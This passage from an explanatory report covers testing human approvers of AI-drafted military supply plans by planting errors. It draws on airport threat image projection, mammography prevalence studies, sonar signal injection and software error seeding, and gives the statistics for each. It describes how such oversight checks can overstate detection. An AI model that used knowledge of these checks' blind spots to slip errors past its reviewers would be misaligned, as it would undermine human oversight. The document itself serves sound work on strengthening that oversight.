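The limit in the last column is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of planted errors. Dividing three by *n* gives nearly the same answer, a rule of thumb that *Counting the Bandages* applies to audits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples above 30. For ten trials, the rule gives 30 per cent instead of 26. To show that an officer misses fewer than one error in 20, the tester needs 59 catches in a row, which would take more than a year at one planted error a week. To show that the officer misses fewer than one in 100, the tester needs 299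 in a row.

Small samples cause more trouble for d′ than for the hit rate. If an officer catches every planted error, z(100%) is infinite and d′ has no usable value. One common fix, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of planted errors and sound controls. Ten hits out of ten then becomes 95.5 per cent, and a hundred out of a hundred becomes 99.5. The adjusted d′ of a flawless officer therefore depends on the length of the test, so testers shouldn't use it to rank two flawless officers who took tests of different lengths.

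Suppose reviewers A and B each see 10 planted errors and 20 sound controls. The gap between their d′ values is about 0.6, with a margin of error of about ±1.7. To have an 80% chance of showing that B is the better judge, the tester would need roughly 150 planted errors and 300 sound controls for each reviewer. The short test is more reliable for comparing their criteria, because the gap in c is larger and its margin of error is half as big. More often than not, it would show that A rejects more readily than B. A tester with a few dozen drafts can therefore probably spot an officer who rejects far too much or far too little, but can't rank officers by skill.

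### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many of the AI's own errors slipped through. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method for software in the early 1970s. Someone adds known bugs to a program without telling the testers which they are, and the testers then look for bugs as usual. NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, gave the formula in a 1981 publication on software testing:

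real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose the reviewers at a headquarters find 15 of 20 planted errors, or three-quarters, and also find 6 real errors. If they find the same share of real errors as planted ones, there were 6 × 20 ÷ 15 = 8 real errors, and they missed 2.

Biologists count fish in much the same way. They net some, tag them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, describes a version that follows the fish method more closely and requires no planting. Two people independently look for errors in the same material. If one officer finds 8 flawed drafts, a second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, the second officer found half of what the first did. The second officer's 6 are then probably half of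 the total, so there were about 12 flawed drafts, of which the two officers together found 10 and missed about 2. A headquarters that doesn't want to deceive its staff could use this version, but it requires a second full review and gives little evidence of how either officer works on an ordinary day.

The estimate can be badly off when the counts are small. The careless officer from earlier, who rejected 4 of the AI's 20 bad drafts, would catch 2 of 10 planted errors on average, and from that the formula would correctly estimate 20 bad drafts. But the officer could easily catch 1 or 3, and the estimate would then be 40 or 13. About one time in ten the officer would catch none, and the formula would give no answer. Even in the example where the approver caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for the catch rate is 51 to 91 per cent, which puts the number of real errors between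 7 and 12. The true uncertainty is wider, because finding 6 real errors also depended partly on luck.

The method works best for showing that few errors are left. Suppose the reviewers find all 20 planted errors and no real ones. If there had been one real error, as hard to find as the planted ones, the chance that the reviewers missed only that one of the 21 is at most 1 in 21. The NBS formula gives the same result, with a confidence of 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent, that no real errors remain.

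All of this assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the planted ones are easier, the reviewers look better than they are and the tester underestimates how many real errors they missed. Suppose the reviewers caught 75 per cent of the planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real ones. The 6 real errors they caught would then be 30 per cent of 20, so they would have approved 14 bad plans, not 2.

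*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, using 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 copies with one planted error each and measured how long each copy ran before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programmers' own errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, and the two kinds were about equally hard overall. But errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, so planting ten wrong sums doesn't guarantee ten equally hard tests. Sometimes a planted error also corrected a real one. The same could happen in a supply plan if the AI overstated a truck's load and the tester planted a lower figure that happened to be right.

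In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), however, twelve language models reviewing code for computer chips missed more real bugs than planted ones. The real bugs were mistakes that a language model had made while writing the code, and the planted ones were small changes that someone had made to correct versions of the same designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Applying Mills's formula to these results would give an estimate of about 9 missed real bugs, a third of the true number. The paper suggests that this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits inside code that the model wrote to look right.

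*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger gap in a test of five language models that review software changes. The models scored 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real ones, using a measure that combines the share of bugs found with the share of warnings that were correct. The planted bugs were short and familiar, with one in each change. The reviewers in both tests were language models, so the gap for people might be smaller or larger. Either way, a tester should at least score errors copied from the AI's past mistakes separately from errors the tester made up.

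Sorting errors by difficulty improves the estimate. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 wrong sums, all of which the reviewers caught, and 10 wrong objectives, of which they caught 5. If the 6 real errors they found were 1 wrong sum and 5 wrong objectives, the estimate is 1 wrong sum and 10 wrong objectives, or 11 real errors. That means an estimated 5 got through, compared with 2 under the unsorted formula. The Polytechnic report works out models of this kind, though they require the tester to decide which category each real error belongs to. They also can't account for a kind of error that nobody planted and no reviewer found.

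### Scoring one officer or a whole headquarters

Suppose 300 officers take a test with ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight. In the long run, 250 careful officers catch 90 per cent of errors and 50 less careful ones catch 60 per cent. About 18 of the careful officers would fail through bad luck, making up three in ten of those who failed, and about 8 of the less careful would pass. With 30 planted errors and a pass mark of 24, six or seven of the careful officers would fail and about one of the less careful would pass. A score from ten errors could reasonably decide who takes a longer test, but it's too unreliable to go in a personnel file.

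Together, the same officers give the tester 3,000 answers, so their average detection rate of 85 per cent is fairly precise for those ten errors. The average doesn't show whether everyone catches 85 per cent or most catch 90 and some catch 60, but the spread of the scores helps to tell these cases apart. If all 300 officers caught 85 per cent, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 errors, compared with about 1.5 for the mix of careful and less careful officers. The commander could learn that some officers are checking badly without being able to name them, which may be enough to decide whether the approval step works.

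When planted errors differ in difficulty, an officer's score should be judged against what experienced colleagues would score on the same errors. Suppose that, under normal time pressure, such colleagues catch three of the ten errors 95 per cent of the time, four of them 60 per cent, and three of them 20 per cent. A typical colleague would then catch about six of the ten, and would score between four and eight 96 per cent of the time. A score of three is lower than bad luck would usually explain. A score of six is normal on this set, but would be poor on a set of easy errors such as wrong sums. To compare officers fairly, the tester should give them all the same errors or adjust each score for the difficulty of the errors that the officer saw. Using the same errors is simpler, but works only until officers start telling each other what to look for.

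For a group score, using the same ten errors for everyone wastes most of the effort. If 100 officers each see those ten, a naive calculation from the 1,000 answers gives a margin of error of 3 points. But the errors differ so much in difficulty that another ten of the same general kind could easily give a quite different average. As a measure of how well the headquarters catches such errors in general, the score has a margin of about 20 points, however many officers take the test. Showing 100 different errors to ten officers each reduces the margin to about 7 points with the same number of answers. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments on only 19 tasks, so they calculated their uncertainty by task.

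Pooling everyone's hits and false alarms before calculating d′ is also a mistake, unless the officers have similar sensitivity and thresholds. Suppose two officers each have a d′ of 2. One rejects freely, catching 98 per cent of errors and rejecting half of the sound drafts. The other rejects reluctantly, catching half of the errors and rejecting 2 per cent of the sound drafts. Together they catch 74 per cent of errors and reject 26 per cent of sound drafts, which gives a d′ of only 1.3. The commander would conclude that the officers are not very good at telling sound drafts from flawed ones and might send them both for training, but they need to agree on how much doubt justifies rejecting a draft.

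## Weapon images planted in airport screening and whether they predict real detection

A catch rate on planted errors is useful only if the people who catch those errors also catch real ones. Airports have a lot of evidence on this. Most use software that plants images of weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. At one European airport, researchers compared the results from more than a million of these planted images with the results of tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

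### How the software plants a weapon

Airports call the method threat image projection, or TIP. The software has a library of X-ray images of weapons with no bag around them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied an airport with two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images. About 600 to 650 of these showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each weapon appeared in four images from different angles, so a library held about 250 weapons.

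The screening software picks some bags at random, usually between 1 and 4 per cent, and adds a weapon image at a random position in the picture of each one. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software added an image. If it did, the image disappears and the screener inspects the bag again, since it could still contain a real threat. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. Missing an added weapon does no harm, but the screener gets a message about that too.

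The system stores each hit and miss under the screener's login, and airports often total them every six months. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to take extra training and pass an image test before returning to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never find one, so airports use threat image projection (TIP) to keep screeners alert as well as to measure their performance. Screeners at the airport Buser studied knew they were being monitored, so their scores may overstate how well they would search without monitoring.

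### How many images it takes to tell screeners apart

Buser and colleagues had results for 1,199,838 projected weapon images shown to 728 screeners from July 2015 to June 2019. The average screener was shown 345 of these images in half a year. The software projected them onto 2.9 per cent of bags, so the average screener inspected about 12,000 bags in that time.

The software chooses the weapon, the bag and the position at random, so one screener may get a gun on top of a purse while another gets a bomb behind a laptop. Scores therefore depend partly on luck, and psychologists measure how much with a figure called reliability. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variance in scores comes from real differences between screeners and 30 per cent from chance, including the chance of getting easy images.

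To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues split each screener's results at random into two halves that covered the same period, and checked whether the screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the correlations. Each half contains only half of the images, however, and a shorter test is less reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, corrects for this:

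r₂ = *k* × r₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, *k* is how many times longer the new test is, and r₂ is the reliability of the new test. The formula follows from the definition of reliability as *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*), where *T* is the variance in scores from real differences and *E* is the variance from chance. Making the test *k* times longer leaves *T* unchanged but divides *E* by *k*, because chance differences average out. That gives a reliability of *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*/*k*), which rearranges into the formula. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises the reliability to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 requires a test almost four times as long as the original.

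The formula assumes that every image measures the same ability and that chance affects each result separately. These assumptions may not hold, because every image is different and a screener's performance may change over six months. Buser and colleagues therefore also measured reliability directly for tests of different lengths, and the formula predicted it well. They then used the formula to calculate how many projected weapons each screener would need to see in half a year.

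| Reliability | Weapons needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Weapons needed, eighth half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

Textbooks on testing accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups or as a first indication. For decisions that affect a person, such as sending them for retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the eighth half-year, four in five screeners had still seen too few weapons for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody had seen enough for 0.9.

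Reliability measures how well scores separate screeners from one another, but not how far a single score may be off. If the airport based each score on 100 weapons, a screener who catches 85 per cent in the long run would fall below a minimum of 80 per cent about one time in 15.

The number of weapons needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years because the scores rose. About 100 were enough in the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90 per cent. As the average kept rising and more screeners approached a perfect score, the differences between them shrank. For example, if the average screener catches 85 per cent of 100 weapons and the real differences between screeners have a standard deviation of 6 points, luck adds a standard deviation of about 3.6 points and the reliability is 0.74. If the average rises to 95 per cent and the real differences shrink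 to 2 points, luck adds 2.2 points, which is more than the real differences, and the reliability falls to 0.46.

Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. A screener who stayed all four years would have seen each weapon about five times. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate nears 90 per cent. That would restore the differences between screeners' scores, but it would also lower everyone's score. The airport could then compare this year's hit rate with last year's only if it kept some of the old images and scored them separately.

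A ceiling effect may also explain an earlier, less favourable result. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For 333 screeners of cabin bags, the correlation was 0.33 after seven months, or about 0.50 with the Spearman–Brown correction, which they didn't apply. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Nearly all the cabin screeners had very high hit rates, while the hold-baggage images were harder.

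The two groups also saw different kinds of images. Hold screeners usually work away from the passengers, so the software can show them prepared pictures of whole bags that aren't on the belt. Each of 64 bombs appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty, always in the same position, and the screeners also saw each bag without its bomb. Fixed positions remove some of the luck, but the comparison can't show how much of the higher reliability came from them and how much from the harder images.

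A headquarters shouldn't copy the figure of 100, because the number needed depends on how much the people under test differ. In the earlier example, 50 of the 300 staff officers catch far fewer errors than the rest, so the officers differ far more than the screeners did. Ten planted errors each would give a reliability of 0.52, 22 would be enough for 0.7, and 83 would be enough for 0.9. If each officer received one planted error a week, reaching 0.7 would take 22 weeks and reaching 0.9 would take more than a year and a half.

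### Do the scores match covert tests?

Scores on planted images can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-made images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which the airport told auditors to smuggle a gun, knife, fake bomb or similar item through security. They used 1,184 of these tests, all with the item in a cabin bag. The paper reports that number in its abstract and its account of the analysis, but it gives 1,194 in another passage, and its counts by type of weapon add up to 1,483.

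Screeners caught the item in 79 per cent of covert tests, and those with higher TIP hit rates caught it more often. The odds of catching it were 1.46 times as high for each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate. The paper's text gives 1.48, but its table gives 1.46, which matches the model's coefficient. If the average screener catches 79 per cent, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 85 per cent, and a screener one standard deviation below would catch about 72 per cent.

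This 13-point gap between better and worse screeners is useful, but the study doesn't establish its cause. The TIP system counted every rejected bag without a projected weapon as a false alarm, though screeners rejected many of these bags for good reason, such as a bottle over the 100 ml limit. A screener who sends more bags for a hand search will catch more projected weapons and more smuggled ones without being any better at recognising them. Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual cabin screeners rejected between 0 and 19 per cent of bags with no projected weapon.

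Even with a false alarm rate, d′ would be misleading here. Buser's (2023) dissertation, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites several studies in which harmless bags varied less in how suspicious they looked than bags with weapons did, with a bell curve only about 0.6 times as wide. With these curves, a screener could go from catching 80 per cent of weapons with 5 per cent false alarms to catching 91 per cent with 20 per cent false alarms just by objecting more readily, and their d′ would drop from 2.5 to 2.2. Buser favours a related measure, *d*ₐ, which allows for unequal widths and wouldn't change. Planted errors in supply plans probably have the same problem, since a wrong sum is easier to notice than a missing option.

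Screeners faced an average of 2.5 covert tests each, too few to show much about any one person, so the link appears only when the results of hundreds of screeners are pooled. The TIP scores came from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so the study shows that TIP scores and covert test results are correlated, not that an earlier score predicts a later result. Screeners learned their result after each covert test, and those who failed may have become more careful, which would have weakened the link.

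American data were less clear. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) compared TIP scores with covert tests in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, and found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The paper mainly tested a tablet game with 72 simulated bags, and scores on the game did predict how accurately and quickly Transportation Security Administration officers worked at the checkpoint.

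A missing correlation is weak evidence against TIP if each officer faced only a few covert tests. Suppose screeners' long-run catch rates in covert tests have a standard deviation of 10 points around 79 per cent. Luck alone would give scores from three tests a standard deviation of about 23 points, so even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with them at only 0.4. Buser's larger study is therefore better evidence than Mitroff's null result, but it covers a single airport. Two of its authors, Schwaninger and Sterchi, are affiliated with CASRA, a research centre in Zurich that develops tests for selecting and certifying screeners. A repeat of the study elsewhere by researchers with no such connection would help.

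### Why a score of 90 per cent overstates real detection

A screener who catches 90 per cent of the weapon images planted by threat image projection (TIP) will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates were higher for TIP than for covert tests, in which screeners missed about one item in five, twice the miss rate that a TIP score of 90 per cent suggests.

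Some projected weapons are easy to find because the software puts them in places that no smuggler would choose. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from an airport where the hit rate was 88 per cent. After correction for the extra missed images in the sample, 34 per cent showed either a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. In one image, a bomb passed through the solid heel of a shoe, and in another, a gun lay on a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent of those with the weapon in a bag. The screeners may have misjudged some images, since they hardly ever see a real bomb.

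Visible flaws in the projected images mattered less than how simple the bags were. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 other screeners to search the same pictures, with and without the weapons. Screeners found a weapon more easily when it lay at an odd angle to its surroundings. But only about one image in six had this flaw, and without it the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered detection by about 10 points. Some screeners recognise projected images by their looks, but that seems to account for little of the gap.

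Covert tests don't give the true detection rate either, because it depends on how well the item is hidden. The airport graded its covert tests by difficulty. Rough calculations from the coefficients that Buser and colleagues report suggest that, at one checkpoint, a screener with an average TIP score would find a gun in 82 per cent of the easiest tests, 61 per cent of the middle group and 35 per cent of the hardest. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher would find it in 44 per cent of the hardest tests. Staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result, so they may have graded missed items as harder, which would exaggerate these gaps. Still, a determined attacker would presumably hide a weapon as well as possible, so the lowest figure may be the most relevant for that threat.

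TIP scores are therefore better for ranking screeners, or for tracking a group over time, than for estimating how many weapons get through. Mills's formula also gives poor estimates when planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

### What carries over to AI recommendations

An organisation that tests approvers is better placed than an airport to check whether its scores predict real detection, because AI systems make real errors far more often than passengers carry bombs. It could audit a sample of the plans officers had reviewed, find the AI's real errors, and see whether officers who scored high on planted errors had caught more of them. A few real errors per officer might be enough with several hundred officers, since Buser and colleagues found their link with two or three covert tests per screener.

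A tester can plant an error in a plan in two ways, which correspond to the two kinds of TIP image. The tester can change a live draft, as the software changes a picture of a cabin bag, or write a complete fake draft, like the prepared pictures of hold baggage. Fake drafts can be checked in advance and given to everyone, along with sound drafts as controls. But an officer who knows the units may notice that a convoy doesn't exist, just as a cabin screener would notice that the bag on the screen isn't the one on the belt. Changing a live draft avoids this, but an officer who catches the flaw would then have to review the original draft as well, and if the officer misses it, someone else has to stop the altered plan from going out.

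Software could plant some flaws in live drafts as easily as it projects an image of a gun. It could replace any stock figure with last week's, or alter one number in a sum, without anyone writing a new plan. Some of these changes would be poor tests, like the gun on the purse, because last week's figure might be the same as this week's or so different that anyone would notice. Software that only swaps figures couldn't plant a wrong objective, because the rest of the draft would have to change with it.

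Planting the same flaws many times would show how hard each one is to catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated how often screeners missed each weapon image, based on an average of about 375 projections per image. A headquarters with hundreds of officers could do the same and rely less on a few colleagues' trials of the drafts to judge difficulty. It should also vary where it plants the flaws. A wrong figure is easy to spot in a half-page draft, like a bomb in an almost empty tray, so scores from such drafts would be weak evidence of how well officers check long plans.

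The library of planted errors would need updating whenever the AI system changed. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, describes the difficulty of using TIP with newer scanners that produce three-dimensional images. Similarly, errors copied from one AI model's drafts may not resemble the next model's mistakes.

The airport results don't measure automation bias, because the machines that Buser and colleagues studied didn't detect explosives automatically. Screeners searched each image without a computer's assessment of it. A staff officer starts with a recommendation that already looks finished, and may be less inclined to search for errors. TIP data from newer equipment would be a closer comparison, since CASRA says that automated explosives detection is standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin bags.

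Scoring is also much simpler at an airport, because nobody disputes that a projected gun is a gun. A screener can complain that it was impossible to see, but can't claim that letting it through was the right decision, as an officer can after approving a plan. Suppose the tester's copy ignores a Wednesday deadline and recommends the train, and the officer approves it. Asked why, the officer says that a colleague at the division had phoned to say the lead battalion would move a day later. The tester may have no way to find out whether the officer knew this at the time or thought of it afterwards.

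To limit such disputes, the tester could use only the altered drafts that every experienced colleague rejects for the same reason in a trial. The scores would be easier to defend, but the test would leave out flaws that good planners argue about, and the AI's real mistakes probably include many of those. An officer's score would then overstate how well they handle the AI's less clear-cut mistakes.

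## How the rarity of errors changes detection in mammography and sonar

Planting errors also changes how often approvers see errors, which matters because people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which he and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. False alarms fell at the same time. The volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked, much as an officer can keep a draft open, so a time limit didn't cause the misses.

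### Why rare errors get past people who are looking

The volunteers missed more tools and gave fewer false alarms, which suggests that they mainly raised their criterion (c), meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a tool. This is often sensible, because someone who thinks they have seen something very rare is usually wrong.

Take an officer as good at telling flawed drafts from sound ones as Reviewer B, with a d′ of 2.2, who wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible. On the bell-curve model, an impression that lies *x* standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves is e^(d′ × *x*) times as likely to come from a flawed draft as from a sound one, before allowing for how rare flawed drafts are. The officer should reject a draft once that ratio exceeds the number of sound drafts for each flawed one, which is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. The best threshold is therefore

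c = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ d′

If half the drafts are flawed, the threshold is 0, and the officer catches 86 per cent of the errors and rejects 14 per cent of the sound drafts. If 2 per cent are flawed, the threshold rises to 1.8, and the same officer catches only 25 per cent of the errors and rejects 0.2 per cent of the sound drafts. On a day with 200 drafts, 4 of them flawed, the officer would make about three mistakes with the threshold at 1.8 and about 27 with it at 0. Nearly all of the 27 would be sound drafts rejected. A commander who fears bad plans more than delays would still want a threshold below 1.8.

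Wolfe considers the raised criterion an important part of the effect, but not all of it. In his 2010 model with Michael Van Wert, people searching a picture decide how much evidence they need about each item and when to stop looking, and they stop sooner when targets are rare. An officer could miss the weak bridge by seeing the limit and thinking it was probably fine, or by closing the draft before getting to it.

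Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. Chen and Howe report that making people spend longer on a difficult search didn't reduce their misses. Letting people correct their last answer helped in easy searches, where some misses were slips made out of habit by pressing the button for "nothing there", but not in hard ones. Adding a second searcher helped little because the second tended to miss the same targets as the first. The estimate that compares two officers' lists of flawed drafts assumes that one officer's misses don't predict the other's. If both tend to miss the same errors, more errors remain than the estimate suggests.

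### Fifty cancers in a hospital's ordinary workload

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experienced radiologists show the same effect in their daily work. In routine breast screening, about 3 in 1,000 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) show a cancer. Birdwell, a radiologist, selected 50 mammograms showing cancers that a biopsy had confirmed and 50 from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancers were on images taken a year or two before the diagnosis, which a radiologist had read as normal but on which Birdwell could see the tumour in hindsight.

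Over nine months, the team slipped these cases into the screening workload of a large teaching hospital, where radiologists read mammograms in batches, hours or days after the patients' visits. The team gave each planted case a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number, along with a suitable medical history, and kept only the true year of birth. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had between 5 and 30 years of experience. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned then that it was planted, and the team kept all the planted cases out of the official reporting. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part. They presumably knew that test cases would come, but not when, and none reported recognising one.

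The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Those figures imply roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms, about 20 of them with cancer, so most of the cancers in the radiologists' caseload were planted. Cancer was still rare, and Evans and colleagues thought the change was too small to affect how the radiologists searched.

Nine months after the last planted case, six of the 14 readers each went through all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half of the cases were cancers.

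| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is unlikely to be due to chance. If the radiologists had missed cancers at the laboratory rate in their ordinary work, they would have missed about 6 of the 50, with less than a one in a thousand chance of missing 15 or more. The 15 cancers they missed were visible, since in the laboratory all six radiologists found the same seven of them and at least one found each of the other eight. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

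By the formulas for d′ and c, the radiologists' criterion was about +0.2 in their ordinary work and −0.3 in the laboratory, a shift of 0.4 with a margin of error of about 0.3. Their sensitivity was lower in ordinary work, at 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.6, so it could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and others in which rarity didn't change how well radiologists could tell cancer from normal tissue. A later analysis of the same data found that rarity did change their confidence ratings, as a shift in criterion would.

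### What else differed between the clinic and the laboratory

The radiologists may have found more cancers in the laboratory for reasons other than how common the cancers were. In the clinic, a false alarm means that a healthy woman has to come back for more tests. A false alarm in the laboratory had no such consequence, which gave the radiologists a reason to report more of the doubtful cases even if cancers were as rare as in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that someone would score every answer.

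Evans and colleagues reply that any other explanation would have to make experts miss more cancers when they believed the patients were real, when if anything they should have tried harder. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the radiologists were careless in the clinic, but it doesn't address the consequences of false alarms. Other explanations are easier to rule out. The radiologists don't seem to have remembered the cases, because leaving out any that the same person had read in the clinic made no difference. The results also looked similar when Evans and colleagues counted only the clinic readings by the six radiologists who came to the laboratory, though those were 41 per cent of the total.

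A cleaner experiment would have been impractical. Radiologists would notice at once if even a tenth of their ordinary mammograms showed cancer, and matching the clinic's low cancer rate in the laboratory would mean asking them to read thousands of normal images. Evans and colleagues suggest also planting cases at the next stage of care, where women called back for further tests are much more likely to have cancer, and comparing the miss rates.

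The gap is useful to testers even if its cause is unknown. A hospital that tested its radiologists only in an announced session, where 50 per cent of the cases were cancers, would have concluded that they missed 12 per cent of cancers, when they were missing 30 per cent of the same cancers at work. A headquarters that gathers its officers for a morning to review 20 drafts, 10 of them flawed, is running the same kind of test and could likewise underestimate how many errors they miss at work.

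The 30 per cent may also be close to the miss rate for real patients. Wolfe cites estimates that screening misses 20 to 30 per cent of cancers, and infers that rarity might account for perhaps half of the misses. The match could be a coincidence, since Birdwell chose the cases and Wolfe calls the cancers fairly subtle. But few tests with planted errors have been compared with real miss rates at all.

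Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make planted cases a routine, fairly unobtrusive way to assess radiologists individually or as a group. Audits of old images produce less consistent results, with miss rates from 10 to 35 per cent, depending partly on whether the auditor knows that the patient later had cancer. Planting cases took a lot of work in this study because the team had to invent the records for each case, but a hospital could automate much of that.

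The pace would still be too slow for assessing individuals. Each radiologist encountered three or four planted cancers in nine months, and at that rate would need more than six years to encounter 30. The group result is more useful, although with 15 misses out of 50, the group's true miss rate could be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent.

### Artificial signals on radar and sonar

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more of them could help approvers catch more of the real ones. Psychologists tried something similar with military watchkeepers long before anyone tried it with radiologists.

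*Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) traces research on vigilance to the Second World War, when British airmen using radar to search for submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and found that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour. Later research found that watchkeepers often see as well at the end of a watch as at the beginning but become more reluctant to report anything, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are.

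*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, a master's thesis by Reece (1973), describes a theory by the psychologist C. H. Baker in which this reluctance reinforces itself. A watchkeeper who misses a signal thinks signals are rarer than they are, so they miss more and lower their estimate again. An officer who approves a bad plan and never learns it was bad could likewise come to expect fewer bad plans and miss more of them.

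Adding artificial signals to the real ones could break this circle, particularly if the watchkeeper is told about each one they miss. Reece describes a 1964 experiment in which Robert Wilkinson had people listen for tones that differed slightly in length from the rest, for an hour a day over five days. When he added 40 artificial signals and told listeners how they had done, they caught more of the real signals but also raised more false alarms. In her own experiment, Reece kept the rate of real signals constant and increased the rate of artificial ones during the session. This prevented performance from declining, as did increasing the rate of real signals. She also cites a 1965 study by Budin in which a few artificial signals kept performance steady but a large number made the decline worse.

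Artificial signals don't always improve detection. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes an experiment for the US Army in which trainees watched a ring of red lamps that lit up in turn and pressed a button when one failed to light. This happened 12 times an hour for 135 minutes. Some groups also had to respond to false signals, either a separate indicator light or a loud tone. These groups caught no more of the failed lamps than the group without false signals, and if anything slightly fewer. In other experiments in the series, trainees did better if they had ten-minute breaks, or if an officer or sergeant occasionally dropped in and pointed out what they had missed.

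The false signals may not have worked because they were nothing like the failed lamps. Chen and Howe describe supporting experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. People looking for any kind of tool were better at finding a rare one when another tool appeared often. But when people were looking for guns, putting a water bottle in 44 per cent of the pictures didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. By analogy, planting arithmetic slips may not help an officer notice that a draft leaves out the north road.

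Sonar operators, who search for submarines by sound, have much the same difficulty as the wartime airmen. *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Mackie, 1967), a summary of nine years of research for the US Navy, reports that targets were rare and operators almost never learned how well they had done. Mackie thought the most important subjective influence on detection, apart from alertness, was the operator's idea of which echoes were worth investigating.

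Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection and performance feedback*, ran four experiments in which they injected artificial targets into the display and gave operators feedback on their performance. The operators detected targets markedly faster, and the advantage generally grew the longer they had been on watch. They also spent more time looking at the display. Their reporting threshold fell, but their detection efficiency also rose, so they were not merely reporting targets more readily. False alarms rose modestly, and the operators quickly recognised most of them as false. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for a new system, confirmed the benefits.

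Mackie and colleagues also showed that the higher frequency of targets didn't account for the whole benefit, so the feedback probably mattered too. An organisation that wants alert approvers therefore has reason to tell them about the errors they miss instead of planting errors silently. The benefit would probably be smaller in an office than in sonar. A sonar operator who looks away can miss a faint echo for good, so watching the screen for longer helps, whereas an error in a draft plan stays there and an officer has to work out that something is wrong.

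### Alerted and unalerted search

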